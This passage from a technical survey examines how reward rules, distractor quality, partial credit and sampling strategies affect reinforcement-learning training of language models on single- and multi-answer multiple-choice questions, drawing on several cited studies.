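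GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so the rule with the widest gap in reward need not have the widest gap in advantage. The next table shows the difference in average advantage between the responses of the same solver and guesser as before. It assumes the group is large enough that chance variation in its make-up doesn't matter.

| Responses from the solver | Single-answer question | All-or-nothing | Per-option credit |
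|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 1.31 | 1.23 | 1.38 |
| One in ten | 1.40 | 1.78 | 1.44 |

When half the responses come from the solver, per-option credit best separates them from guesses, even though its raw gap is only 0.4. It still gives 0.75 to a solver response with one mistake, whereas all-or-nothing gives 0 to more than a third of the solver's responses and to most guesses. When solver responses are rare, all-or-nothing separates them best, because most of the group earns 0 and a success stands out. But a group of eight will then often contain no solver responses.

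Wang and colleagues argue that GRPO's extra weight on rare successes teaches the policy to guess. Their alternative, SignBalance, gives every success the same advantage, c, and every failure −c × (right/wrong), where "right" and "wrong" are again the numbers of right and wrong responses. With c = 1 and one success in eight responses, the success gets 1 and each failure gets −1/7. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on MATH and tested it on eight mathematics test sets. On AQuA, which consists of five-option algebra problems, the model scored 35.4% after SignBalance and 29.5% after GRPO. Its average over all eight sets was 36.6% after SignBalance and 34.2% after GRPO, although SignBalance did worse on MATH-500, which has no answer options (53.6% against 56.6%).

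These results are weak evidence that lucky hits were the cause. DAPO, a variant that keeps GRPO's division by the standard deviation, scored 36.2% on AQuA, higher than SignBalance. DrGRPO, which drops the division and so gives less extra weight to rare successes, scored 26.0%. SignBalance also reduces the extra weight on rare successes whether they are lucky hits or sound solutions, and a lucky hit still has a positive advantage.

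### Guessing with some knowledge

Most guesses draw on some knowledge. According to *A Family of Sequential Item Response Models for Multiple-Choice, Multiple-Attempt Test Items*, an examinee who can eliminate all but two options on a single-answer question has an expected score of 0.5. On a multi-answer question, each option the solver can identify as correct or wrong roughly halves the number of possible answer sets, and so roughly doubles the chance of guessing the right one.

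| Options settled | Single-answer, four options | Multi-answer, four options | Multi-answer, five options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 6.7% | 3.2% |
| 1 | 33.3% | 12.5% | 6.3% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% | 12.5% |
| 3 | 100% | 50% | 25% |

(For the single-answer question, the settled options are distractors. For the multi-answer questions, at least one of them is correct. If they are all distractors, the chances are slightly higher, because the empty set is still ruled out.)

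A policy that knows the right call on two of four options and guesses on the other two gets the exact set 25% of the time, the same as a blind guess on a four-option single-answer question. A policy with only weak hunches does about as well. If it judges each of the four options correctly 70% of the time, independently, it gets the exact set 24% of the time.

Knowing how many options are correct can make partial knowledge much more useful. In the prime-number question, a solver might see that 21, 27 and 33 are divisible by 3 but not know whether 23 and 29 are prime. Three sets remain, {B}, {D} and {B, D}, so a guess among them has a 33% chance of being right. If the solver also knows from the question that two of the numbers are prime, the answer must be {B, D}, and there is no need to test 23 or 29.

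In *SATA-BENCH*, the average exact-match accuracy of three models rose from 33% to 54% when the prompt stated the number of correct options. The models probably often ranked the options well but chose the wrong number of them without that information. None of the 27 models in the main test chose the right number more than 48% of the time. Blind guessing can explain little of the gain, since on a six-option question with two correct options, being told the number raises a blind guesser's chance from 1.6% to only 6.7%.

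*LEXAM* (Fan, Ni and colleagues, 2025) shows how much partial knowledge can help when a question has few answer choices. It took 385 law exam questions, each with five statements to judge, and turned them into single-answer questions whose choices were combinations of those statements. It kept the statements the same but varied the number of choices from four to 32. With 32 choices, every possible combination is listed, so the task is equivalent to a multi-answer question that allows an empty answer and is scored all-or-nothing. The accuracy of Gemini-2.5-Pro, a Google model from 2025, fell from 68.6% with four choices to 35.6% with 32.

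Blind guessing explains only part of the difference. If the model solved some questions and guessed blindly on the rest, its score with 32 choices would imply that it solved about 34% of the questions. It would then have scored about 50% with four choices, but it scored 68.6%. Partial knowledge could explain the rest. Suppose a model is certain about two of the five statements and knows nothing about the other three. With all 32 combinations listed, eight fit what it knows, so it has a 12.5% chance of picking the right one. With four listed, the three wrong choices are drawn at random from the 31 wrong combinations, only seven of which fit what it knows. Often none of those seven is listed, and the model's chance of being right is about 70%. A multi-answer question avoids this problem because it never narrows down the combinations.

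Weaker models seem to rely more on elimination. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (Eltahir, Ahmed et al., 2026) merged the options from several single-answer questions about the same passage into one list and asked models to match each question to its answer. A model that recognises the right answer should do as well as before, but one that picks the least implausible of four options must now also rule out plausible answers to the other questions. On QuALITY, a reading-comprehension test, accuracy fell by 3 percentage points for the strongest model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, and by 24 for Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model. When the wrong options were instead replaced with correct answers from unrelated passages, every text model did at least as well as on the original questions, so the longer list did not cause the drops. The models answered with little or no written reasoning, so the figures may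 not carry over to a policy that reasons at length. They do suggest that elimination will earn the most early in training, when the policy is weakest.

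## Shortcuts that survive, and changes to the questions

A solver can stop at the first correct option on a single-answer question, because the other options must be wrong. On the prime-number question, a policy with this habit would find 23, stop, and answer {B}, which earns 0 under all-or-nothing scoring. Picking only the most plausible option fails because it leaves out the other correct ones, and choosing everything fails whenever the question has a distractor. These shortcuts avoid separating correct options from wrong ones, but giving the exact set requires classifying every option correctly.

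Partial credit often rewards the same shortcuts. Both kinds of subset credit reward {B}. If four of five options are correct, choosing all five earns 0.8 under per-option credit and 0.89 under F1.

These shortcuts still work on some questions under all-or-nothing scoring. When a multi-answer question has just one correct option, picking the most plausible one may earn the full reward. If half of the training questions are like that, a policy could earn up to half of the available reward without choosing a second option. Choosing every option earns the full reward when there are no distractors. A designer can leave out both kinds of question, but that narrows the range for the number of correct options, which helps a policy that guesses this number.

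### Cues in the wording

An option's wording can reveal whether it is correct, as with the hints in the Göttingen dental exams. All-or-nothing scoring makes such a cue less useful unless it is perfectly reliable. A cue that is right about each option 80% of the time, independently, identifies the exact set of correct options on 41% of four-option questions and 11% of ten-option ones.

Researchers look for such cues by hiding part of each test item. Eltahir and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Balepur and colleagues in which language models saw only the answer options. In 11 of 12 cases, the models beat a baseline that always gives the most common answer. In their own tests, Eltahir and colleagues showed models the question and the options but hid the passage. At least two of three models still answered correctly on 49.7% of the questions in QuALITY, compared with 15.6% expected from random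 guessing. On RACE, a set of school reading tests, the figure was 64.4%. Models can also answer some of these questions from general knowledge, so the figures don't measure wording cues alone.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, did the reverse and added options to open-ended factual questions, with five plausible distractors beside each right answer. A model that can answer 40% of the questions without options and guesses among the six options on the rest should score 50% (0.4 + 0.6/6). The models scored well above what this calculation predicted for them. The options therefore help more than random guessing would explain, although some of the gain may come from recognising an answer that the model could not recall.

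All these tests used questions with a single right answer. A similar test for multi-answer questions would show a model the options without the question, ask it for the correct set, and compare its exact-match accuracy with that of guessing based only on how many options are usually correct. If the model did clearly better, the options would contain clues to the correct set.

### Habits about the number of correct options

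Suppose a policy always ranks the correct options above the distractors but cannot tell how many are correct. If 60% of the training questions have two correct options, it can earn the reward on all of those by always choosing its top two. Getting zero on the other 40% gives it some incentive to learn to judge the number of correct options, but it can earn most of the available reward without doing so.

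Models do seem to have difficulty choosing the right number of options. *SATA-BENCH* contains 1,604 questions from six sources, including news articles, biomedical papers and EU laws. OpenAI's o3 had the highest exact-match accuracy of the 27 models tested, at 41.8%. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so this is weak evidence of what the best current models can do. Of the 27 models, 25 chose too few options on average, and the shortfall grew with the number of correct options. Llama 3.1 70B chose 1.1 too few per question. About 90% of the options it chose were correct, but it found only 61% of the correct options and got the exact set on 18% of the questions.

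*SATA-BENCH* suggests that models choose too few options because their training and tests consist mainly of single-answer questions. A further experiment fits this explanation. The researchers split each question into single-answer questions, one for each correct option, and counted a success only if the model got all of them right. The average accuracy of three models rose from 33.0% to 45.5%. Less direct prompts didn't help. Asking the models to examine each option separately made them choose even fewer, and telling them the average number of correct options across the benchmark reduced accuracy to 27.3%.

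These tests used finished models. During training with an all-or-nothing reward, an answer with too few options earns nothing, so the habit should weaken. The policy may then learn to choose whatever number of options is most common in its training set.

*SATA-BENCH* also found that models avoid some option letters. Even for a Gemini model with little of this bias, recall on options labelled M was 6.3% below its average. This could be because M comes near the end of a long list. Shuffling the options, as the benchmark does, prevents a policy from earning rewards by favoring certain letters.

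### Ranking the options and choosing the set

Some recent models return a probability for each option instead of writing an answer. Munot (2026), in *When Multiple Choices Are Correct*, tested three of these "decision models": Jev, Liquid d1 and GPT-6 Luna Decisions. One question asked whether Maria Sharapova or Chanda Rubin is older, and the models were told to choose, from ten passages, every one that supported the answer. One passage gave Sharapova's birth date and another gave Rubin's. All three models gave Rubin's passage a probability of at least 0.93 and Sharapova's at most 0.07.

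The probabilities must add up to 1, so two correct options cannot both receive 0.9, but they could receive 0.5 each. Across three datasets with several correct options per question, the average gap between the most and least probable correct options was 55 to 74 percentage points. Even so, the models usually ranked the options correctly, with no distractor above a correct option in between 52% and 85% of the lists, depending on the model and dataset. But a correct ranking did not guarantee high probabilities. In between 28% and 50% of the correctly ranked lists, one or more of the correct options got less than 1/n, the probability each of the n options would have in an even split.

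Differences in relevance between correct options may contribute to the gaps but do not fully explain them. When Munot listed five identical copies of a correct option, the most and least probable copies still differed by an average of 17 to 79 points.

Choosing every option above a fixed probability therefore works badly. The best cut-offs Munot found for each model and dataset ranged from 0.02 to 0.08. Even with these cut-offs, the chosen set was exactly right in only 34% to 64% of the examples. When Munot removed the most probable correct option and asked again, the average probability of the next correct option rose from 0.11–0.19 to 0.53–0.71.

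*SATA-BENCH* proposes Choice Funnel, a method that exploits the same effect. It selects the model's most probable option, removes it from the list and repeats the question until "none of the above" is the most probable option or a confidence test ends the process. On the small model Phi3-7B, exact-match accuracy was 3% with a fixed cut-off and 29% with Choice Funnel.

Munot did not train any models, and a policy that writes out option letters does not have to divide a fixed amount of probability between them. The results still show that a model can rank the options correctly without producing the correct set. An all-or-nothing reward targets this failure because it depends on the set and not on the ranking.

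### Turning "did" into "didn't"

Multi-answer questions about videos are scarce, so Dang and colleagues made some from single-answer questions. One original question, with five options, asks why a boy picked up a present and moved to the sofa. Changing "did" to "didn't" makes the four wrong options correct and the right one wrong.

The new question is odd because the boy in the video did pick up the present. The four options are correct only in the sense that none of them explains why he picked it up.

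Inversion also gives the policy a cue to how many options are correct. If every negated question has four correct options and every other question has one, the policy can infer the number from the word "didn't". Dang and colleagues try to prevent this by randomly removing some of the correct options, so that negation no longer means that many options are correct.

Dang and colleagues' remedy seems incomplete, because the inverted question still has exactly one distractor, the original right answer, however many correct options they remove. A policy could learn to answer the question as if it had no negation and then choose every other option, which amounts to the original single-answer task. With five options, a policy that had learned the pattern but did not use the video would guess the exact set 20% of the time, compared with 3.2% on an ordinary five-option multi-answer question. Removing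 two correct options would raise the 20% to 33%.

Their main comparisons don't isolate the effect of the removal, but training on inverted questions led to slightly lower exact-match accuracy on multi-answer questions than training on the originals (9.6% against 12.3% with one source of questions, and 1.5% against 2.6% with another).

Inversion works better on questions that already have several correct options and several distractors. Changing "Which of these numbers are prime?" to "Which of these numbers are not prime?" changes the correct set from {B, D} to {A, C, E}, and the new question still makes sense. If the original questions vary in how many options are correct, a model can infer little about that number from the negation.

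### Weak distractors and wrong reasoning

The prime-number question would be much easier with 20, 25 and 30 in place of 21, 27 and 33. A policy could discard every number ending in 0 or 5, choose the rest, {B, D}, and earn the full all-or-nothing reward without checking whether 23 or 29 is prime. If one of the distractors were 51, which looks prime but is 3 × 17, the same policy would include it and earn nothing. A distractor this strong can also deny the reward to a policy that reasons well but makes one mistake.

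A model can also reach the exact set through false claims, or through reasoning that has little connection to its final answer. Liu and colleagues replaced the right option in single-answer questions with "none of the above". The reasoning and the final answer then contradicted each other in 50% of cases, up from 18% on the original questions. In some responses, the model correctly ruled out the wrong options and then chose one of them anyway. A response whose reasoning contradicts its answer still earns the full reward if the final letters happen to be right.

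Better distractors are one possible response. Guo and colleagues tested how the number and strength of distractors affect training. They started with 9,417 ten-option questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge, and used 8,004 for training and the rest for testing. They made versions with two, four, six, eight and ten options by keeping the correct option and a random selection of distractors. They trained two models on each version and tested them on every version. The training followed GRPO but compared each response with the average of the others in its group. This method normally leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, so the extra weight that division gives to rare successes probably had little influence on the results.

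The table gives the accuracy of each trained model on two-option and ten-option tests.

| Options in training | Llama-3.1-8B, two-option test | Llama-3.1-8B, ten-option test | Qwen2-7B, two-option test | Qwen2-7B, ten-option test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80.3% | 52.4% | 77.6% | 46.7% |
| 4 | 80.0% | 56.2% | 72.2% | 48.6% |
| 6 | 79.6% | 57.9% | 71.2% | 49.7% |
| 8 | 76.8% | 58.2% | 67.7% | 48.4% |
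| 10 | 77.0% | 58.6% | 68.7% | 50.1% |

Llama did best on each of the five tests when it was trained with the same number of options as the test. Qwen2 followed this pattern on three of the five. When the counts differed, training with more options than the test had usually hurt performance less than training with fewer.

The models seem to adapt to the options they see in training. After training with two options, both models chose A and B too often on ten-option questions, even though each letter was equally likely to be correct. Training on an equal mix of all five versions worked nearly as well on average as training on the best single version (66.0% against 66.1% for Llama, and 58.8% against 59.2% for Qwen2).

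Guo and colleagues also expanded two-option questions to ten by asking a language model to write eight more distractors. Qwen2 scored 50.7% on the ten-option test after training on questions it had expanded itself, slightly above the 50.1% it scored after training on the original ten-option questions. Llama reached 56.1%, recovering only part of the loss.

### Choosing and rewriting distractors

Guo and colleagues measured a distractor's strength by having a model answer each question eight times and counting how many wrong answers chose that distractor. They then trained models on two-option questions with the weakest distractor, the strongest, or a random one, and tested them on ten-option questions.

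| Distractor in training | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 49.36% | 39.87% |
| Random | 52.44% | 46.66% |
| Strongest | 53.22% | 46.98% |

(In each column, the model's own answers determined which distractors were weakest and strongest.)

Most of the difference comes from the weak distractors. For Qwen2, the strongest distractor was only 0.32 points better than a random one, while the weakest was 6.79 points worse. With weak distractors, the policy soon answered many training questions correctly in every response, so it could learn nothing more from them. Its responses also became shorter, which may mean it was skipping some reasoning.

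Guo and colleagues used this measure of strength in a method for rewriting distractors, Iterative Distractor Curation (IDC):

1. The model to be trained answers the question several times. IDC discards any distractor that none of the wrong answers chose.
2. A language model writes replacements. A separate check rejects any that mean the same as the correct answer, and IDC keeps those that attract at least one wrong answer.
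3. Once every place is full, IDC tries to replace the weakest distractor, and keeps the new one only if it is stronger.
4. After seven rounds, IDC picks the version with the most effective distractors. If several versions tie, it picks the one that the model answers correctly least often.

They applied IDC to MedQA, a set of four-option medical exam questions, and tested the trained models on five medical datasets. The average accuracies were:

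| Training | Qwen2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.39% | 48.63% |
| Original options | 40.89% | 49.45% |
| Short answers (best of three conversion methods) | 40.89% | 50.91% |
| IDC | 42.62% | 51.90% |

IDC's headline gains of 3.23 and 3.27 points are relative to the untrained models. Its gains over training on the original options, 1.73 and 2.45 points, better measure what rewriting the distractors adds.

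Guo and colleagues also repeated the experiment three times, but it is still unclear how reliable those smaller gains are, because the repeats' averages for training on the original options (39.33% and 48.59%) almost match those of the untrained models in the main experiment. A smaller test on law questions gives clearer support. Over three runs, Qwen2.5-14B averaged 68.3% after training on the original options and 71.1% with IDC.

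IDC also reduced spurious rewards from 26.0% to 11.0% of the responses checked. Seven rounds of IDC took about an hour and a half, while the training itself took 18 to 20 hours.

These experiments all used single-answer questions. The finding about weak distractors probably carries over to multi-answer questions, because a policy can discard a weak distractor the same way under any scoring rule. The effect of mismatched option counts may carry over too, and a mismatch in the number of *correct* options could do similar damage. There is no direct evidence for either of these effects from multi-answer training.

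IDC would need a stricter check for multi-answer questions. On single-answer questions, it checks for new distractors that mean the same as the correct answer, such as "thiamine" when the answer is "vitamin B1". This check found at least one in 4.4% of the 5,000 questions that Guo and colleagues examined. But a new option in a multi-answer question can be correct without meaning the same as any existing option. If a language model replaced 21 with 31 in the prime-number question, 31 would be correct because it is prime, though it doesn't mean the same as 23 or 29. The stored correct set would then be wrong, and all-or-nothing scoring would give correct answers 0.

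### Rewriting questions without options

Another approach is to remove the options altogether. According to Guo and colleagues, the developers of Kimi k1.5 and Seed-Thinking-v1.5, two reasoning models from 2025, discarded multiple-choice questions or converted them to open-ended ones because they believed the format harmed training.

Removing the options leaves many questions without a clear answer. In Liu and colleagues' samples, only 48.9% of the questions from MMLU-Pro and 44.1% of those from MMMU, a college-level test with images, still made sense without options. Their method, ReVeL, therefore uses a language model to rewrite each question in one of four ways. The answer can be a number with specified units, a keyword with a list of accepted synonyms, or a short free answer that a language model has to judge. If the question depends on its options, ReVeL turns each option into a statement,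 and the answer is a list of true/false verdicts.

This last type is effectively a multi-answer question, and the scoring is all-or-nothing if the checker accepts only a fully correct list. But each original question had one correct option, so each list contains exactly one "true". A policy that learns this has a 20% chance of guessing a five-option list correctly, the same as on the original question.

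Liu and colleagues trained two image-reading models on about 5,000 questions, in either their original or rewritten form. They tested each model on four benchmarks, with both multiple-choice and rewritten versions of the questions.

| Training | 3B model, multiple-choice | 3B model, rewritten | 7B model, multiple-choice | 7B model, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.6% | 21.3% | 43.7% | 28.5% |
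| Original questions | 40.5% | 19.7% | 47.8% | 24.7% |
| Rewritten questions | 40.7% | 28.0% | 46.8% | 34.0% |

Training on the original multiple-choice questions made both models worse at the rewritten ones. Training on rewritten questions produced scores 8.3 and 9.3 points higher on the rewritten tests, with little change on the multiple-choice tests. Some of this gain could come from practice with ReVeL's answer formats. Half of the questions in the EMMA benchmark became true/false lists, and the smaller model gained the most on EMMA. Without EMMA, the smaller model's gain falls to about 5.9 points, while the larger model's stays at about 9.7.

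Guo and colleagues found less benefit from rewriting. Compared with training on the original options, converting MedQA to short answers did not improve Qwen2's average score and improved Llama's by at most 1.5 points. However, four of their five tests were multiple-choice, and Liu and colleagues also found little benefit on multiple-choice tests. Rewriting the training questions therefore seems to do little to improve performance on questions that come with options.

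Rewriting also makes checking harder. An all-or-nothing checker only has to compare two sets of letters, but ReVeL still needed a language model to judge the answers to 4% to 28% of questions, depending on the benchmark. Liu and colleagues compared ReVeL's checker with a language-model judge on 600 responses. ReVeL's checker was right 98.5% of the time and the judge 97.3%, and ReVeL's accepted fewer wrong answers (0.3% against 2.0%).

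In *FEVO*, Pang, Ouyang and colleagues (2025) used rewritten questions to train a model for finance. They had DeepSeek-R1 turn questions with one or several correct options into open-ended ones, to make guessing harder. One question could yield several new ones, each based on a different option. They then kept only the questions that were clear, complete and solvable and had easily checked answers, about 32,000 in all. Their main comparison varies the training before reinforcement learning, so it does not isolate the effect of rewriting.

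Rewriting questions as open-ended and scoring them all-or-nothing suit different kinds of questions. "What is the capital of Australia?" needs no options, and removing them prevents a policy from finding the answer by elimination. Most multi-answer questions ask which of the listed options have some property, and Guo and colleagues' filter marks such questions as impossible to convert. Removing the options also discards the distractors, which may represent mistakes that an expert expects people to make. The policy then encounters those mistakes only if it makes them itself.

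### Pooling the options of several questions

Eltahir and colleagues merge the options of several single-answer questions into one list, keeping the distractors. The questions can share a passage, an image or just a topic, and the model may use each option only once. Five questions with four options each produce a list of 20. A random guesser has a 1/(20 × 19 × 18 × 17 × 16) chance of matching all five correctly, or about 1 in 1.9 million, compared with 1 in 1,024 when the questions are separate.

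Pooling reduced the accuracy of all eighteen models that Eltahir and colleagues tested. The strongest, Gemini 3.8 Flash, answered every question correctly in 79% of the QuALITY groups when the questions were separate, and in 68% when they were pooled. Qwen2.5-7B's share fell from 20% to 4%. Larger groups were harder. Qwen3-32B got 35% of groups entirely right when they had three questions, and 9% when they had six.

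These tests used models that were already trained, so the effect of training on pooled questions is unknown. A policy as weak as Qwen2.5-7B would rarely receive an all-or-nothing reward for the whole group. Scoring each question separately would reward it more often, and random guesses would still rarely succeed. With 20 options, a random guess at one question is right 5% of the time, about as often as on a multi-answer question with four or five options.

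Pooling needs no new distractors, and a program can check the answers exactly. Its main risk is that an option from one question may also answer another. Eltahir and colleagues used three language models to look for such cases and flagged 7.5% of the QuALITY questions. Of the 300 groups, 83 contained at least one flagged question. In those groups, a reward for the whole group could give 0 to a reasonable set of answers.

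Pooling also doesn't test whether a model can decide how many options are correct, because each question still has exactly one answer. In one variation, Eltahir and colleagues deleted the right answers to two of the five questions and told the models to write "none" where no option fitted. Seven of the eight models with downloadable weights still chose an option for at least 87% of the questions whose right answer was missing. Multi-answer questions directly test whether a model can decide how many options are correct, and they don't need to share a passage or topic with other questions.

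## Too few rewards, or rewards for half-right answers

The main drawback of all-or-nothing scoring is that a weak policy rarely gets a reward. If every response in a GRPO group scores 0, the policy learns nothing from that question. If the policy chooses the exact set with probability p, a group of eight responses contains no success with probability (1 − p)⁸, which is 66% when p is 5%.

| Success rate | No success in 8 responses | No success in 16 | No success in 64 |
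|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | 85% | 53% |
| 5% | 66% | 44% | 4% |
| 10% | 43% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 20% | 17% | 3% | almost never |

Questions with many options can easily produce rates this low. A policy that judges each option correctly 70% of the time, independently, selects the exact correct set on 17% of five-option questions but only 3% of ten-option ones. On the ten-option questions, about 80% of its groups of eight would contain no fully correct answer.

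The signal also disappears when every response to a question is correct. *DAPO* (2025), which describes a system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, reports that the share of such questions kept growing during training. Partial credit doesn't help here, because every response already earns a reward of 1.

### How partial credit restores a signal

Suppose the policy answers the prime-number question eight times and never chooses {B, D}. The table gives the advantage of each response under three rules.

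| Responses | All-or-nothing | Proportional subset credit | Per-option credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| {B}, {B}, {D} | 0 | 1.29 | 0.69 |
| {B, C, D}, {B, D, E} | 0 | −0.77 | 0.69 |
| {A, B} | 0 | −0.77 | −0.23 |
| {A} | 0 | −0.77 | −1.15 |
| {C, E} | 0 | −0.77 | −2.06 |

Both partial-credit rules give the policy something to learn from, though they disagree about {B, C, D}. Flat subset credit of 0.2 would produce exactly the same advantages as proportional credit here, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. In a group with no fully correct response, a small reward for {B} therefore pushes the policy towards {B} as strongly as a large one would. The size of the partial credit matters only when the group also contains {B, D}.

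Subset credit can greatly increase the number of useful groups. If 5% of a policy's responses are {B, D}, 50% are {B} or {D}, and the rest earn nothing under either scheme, then 34% of groups of eight responses have unequal rewards under all-or-nothing, compared with more than 99% under subset credit.

Ahmadi, Masnadi Khiabani and colleagues (2026) used partial credit for this reason in *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards*. A second model checked each answer against a list of clinical criteria, such as advising someone with chest pain to seek emergency care, and the reward depended on how many criteria the answer met. Accuracy on 500 heart-related test questions rose from 36.2% before training to 50.2% after it. But this comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from partial credit rather than from the rest of the training.

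### Sampling more responses

Another remedy keeps the all-or-nothing reward but samples more responses to find successes. Xiong, Ye and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reinforce-Ada* that many groups give no signal because too few responses were sampled. (They say that with a 10% success rate, 19% of eight-response groups contain no success. The correct figure is 43%, which strengthens their argument.) A small mathematics model answered 26.5% of their problems correctly on a single try, but found a correct answer to 81.3% within 256 tries. Larger groups also help with easy questions, because they are more likely to include a failure. After some reinforcement learning, the model got 35.3% of problems right in all of four tries, but only 10.2% in all of 256.

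Sampling hundreds of responses to every question takes too much compute for most training runs, so Xiong and colleagues draw more samples for the hard ones. One version of their method samples each question until it has a set number of correct responses. Another estimates each question's success rate p from earlier passes through the data, then draws samples in proportion to 1/√p and also multiplies the advantages by 1/√p. The estimate never reaches zero, so the method keeps sampling a question even after a run of failures. With the same total number of samples, training converged up to twice as fast as with ordinary GRPO.

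Extra weight cannot replace the extra samples, because it has no effect on a group whose advantages are all zero. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) therefore resamples to find correct responses to hard questions, then increases their advantages.

These methods would be riskier on multi-answer questions than on the mathematics problems in the experiments. Drawing more samples makes it more likely that a policy will find good reasoning, if it is capable of any, but also that it will guess the answer by luck. In 256 blind guesses at a five-option question, a policy is almost certain to hit the exact set at least once, so a success would not show that the policy can solve the question. With a four-option question, the chance of at least one correct blind guess is 99% in a group of 64, compared with 42% in a group of eight. A lone success among 64 responses also has an advantage of 7.94, three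 times as large as in a group of eight.

### Resampling until the rewards differ

*DAPO* introduced dynamic sampling, which throws away groups without a signal and replaces them:

1. The policy answers a batch of questions, 16 times each in *DAPO*'s experiments.
2. The training code discards every question whose responses are all correct or all wrong.
3. It draws more questions and repeats the process until the batch is full.
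4. It updates the policy using only the questions it kept.

The developers trained a model with 32 billion parameters on mathematics problems with whole-number answers. It scored 42 on the 2024 AIME without dynamic sampling and 50 with it. They added dynamic sampling after four other changes to GRPO, so the eight-point gain may partly depend on those changes. The model also reached the same score sooner with dynamic sampling than without it, despite the extra sampling.

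*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) reports a less favourable result. With groups of eight, dynamic sampling raised the quantity that training maximises but not the model's accuracy, and each step required more computation. The paper attributes this to the filter, which can remove all the correct responses to a question and leave only inferior ones. That explanation doesn't fit *DAPO*'s version, which keeps or discards the whole group. Still, the result is a reason not to expect a gain in every setting.

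Dynamic sampling fills the batch with useful groups, but Xiong and colleagues object that if it keeps discarding the hardest questions, the policy never learns to solve them. In multi-answer training, the hardest questions would often be those with the most options, since they have the lowest chance of an exact match.

### Starting with partial credit or easier questions

A designer can also change the reward during training. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tested this on programming puzzles based on *Manufactoria*, a game in which factories sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. In one family of puzzles, the program had to accept every robot whose tape contained a particular sequence of colours. The starting model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, never wrote a fully correct program for these puzzles, even with 128 attempts at each.

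Sun and colleagues compared three reward schemes. With a reward only for programs that passed every test, GRPO made no progress. With a reward equal to the share of tests passed, the model improved for about 100 steps and then levelled off, with fewer than 0.01% of its programs passing every test. The third run began with this partial reward, then switched to rewarding only programs that passed every test. For about 450 steps after the switch, fewer than 1% of programs did so. Then the success rate rose suddenly and ended near 100%.

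This is good evidence that partial credit can start learning when all-or-nothing rewards cannot, though partial credit alone may not finish it. Rewarding the share of tests passed is most like per-option credit, because both count separate parts of the answer. But a model is less likely to fail every attempt on a multi-answer question. With five options, even random guessing has a 98% chance of finding the exact set at least once in 128 attempts, though with ten options the chance is only 12%.

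The method failed even on some of the programming puzzles. On a harder family, the share of tests passed rose a little and levelled off, and the model never wrote a fully correct program. Starting with partial credit is also not always necessary. Sun and colleagues trained the same model to simulate bouncing balls, rewarding only fully correct answers, on a mixture of tasks that included some it could already solve. Its success rate stayed near zero for a long period, then jumped to about 70% around step 200. In other experiments where the model sometimes succeeded at the start, a short phase of partial credit made learning faster and smoother.

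Easier questions can have a similar effect, but they need to exercise the skill that the hard ones require. Sun and colleagues trained the model on basic *Manufactoria* puzzles, then on one of two intermediate families, before returning to the colour-sequence puzzles. The two families were about equally difficult. Training on the one that also involved matching patterns of colours led to near-complete success. The other treated the colours as digits of a number, and the model made little progress afterwards.

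Training on multi-answer questions could start with easier ones that have fewer options. The policy that judges 70% of options correctly would get the exact set on 34% of three-option questions, so most groups of eight would contain at least one success. However, Guo and colleagues found that, for single-answer questions, training with few options can leave a model worse at questions with many. A designer would need to increase the number of options later in training and vary the number of correct ones from the start.

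### How a half-right answer can hold back the right one

Partial credit can also slow training, because the policy can settle on answers that are only partly right. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that this delay can be arbitrarily long.

They study a simplified policy that answers a single question. It gives each possible answer a score and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which makes an answer's probability proportional to e raised to the power of its score. Write π(y) for the probability of answer y, r(y) for its reward, and V for the policy's average reward. If the answers have nothing in common, so that changing one score doesn't affect the others, policy gradient changes the scores according to this rule:

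rate of change of y's score = π(y) × (r(y) − V)

The part in brackets is the answer's advantage, without GRPO's division by the standard deviation. An answer's score grows fastest when the answer is both likely and better than average. A likely answer with a small advantage can therefore gain more than an unlikely answer with a large advantage.

Now suppose the policy chooses {B} 80% of the time and {B, D} 2% of the time. It splits the other 18% evenly among three answers that earn nothing. The table shows what happens with different rewards for {B}.

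| Reward for {B} | Average reward | Growth of {B}'s score | Growth of {B, D}'s score | Probability of {B, D} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.064 | 0.012 | Falls |
| 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.0160 | 0.0164 | Rises slowly |
| 0 | 0.02 | −0.016 | 0.020 | Rises faster |

With half credit, the score of {B} grows more than five times as fast as that of {B, D}. The score of {B, D} also rises, but its probability falls because the probabilities must add up to 1. If {B} earns no reward, it is slightly worse than average, so it loses probability and {B, D} gains. A credit of 0.2 is small enough to avoid the problem in this example.

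The theorem concerns the time that training takes to bring the average reward close to that of the best answer. Let y* be the best answer, here {B, D}, and let π₀(y*) be its probability at the start. The half-right answer must start with a much higher probability and earn more than the policy's average. All the remaining answers must earn less than the average. Under these conditions, for some positive constants c₁ and c₂:

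- if the half-right answer earns partial credit, the time is at least c₁ × π₀(y*)^(−14/13)
- if it earns the minimum reward, the time is at most c₂ × π₀(y*)^(−1)

Rewarding the half-right answer delays learning, and this delay grows without limit as the starting probability π₀(y*) approaches zero.

In the proof, the policy goes through two stages. While other answers are still common, {B} earns more than the average, so its score grows quickly and the probability of {B, D} shrinks. Once almost all the probability is on {B}, the average reward is close to 0.5, so {B} has almost no advantage. {B, D} still has an advantage of about 0.5, but its probability is so small that its score barely changes, and the policy stays near {B} for a long time. If {B} earns nothing, its advantage is negative throughout and the policy moves directly towards {B, D}.

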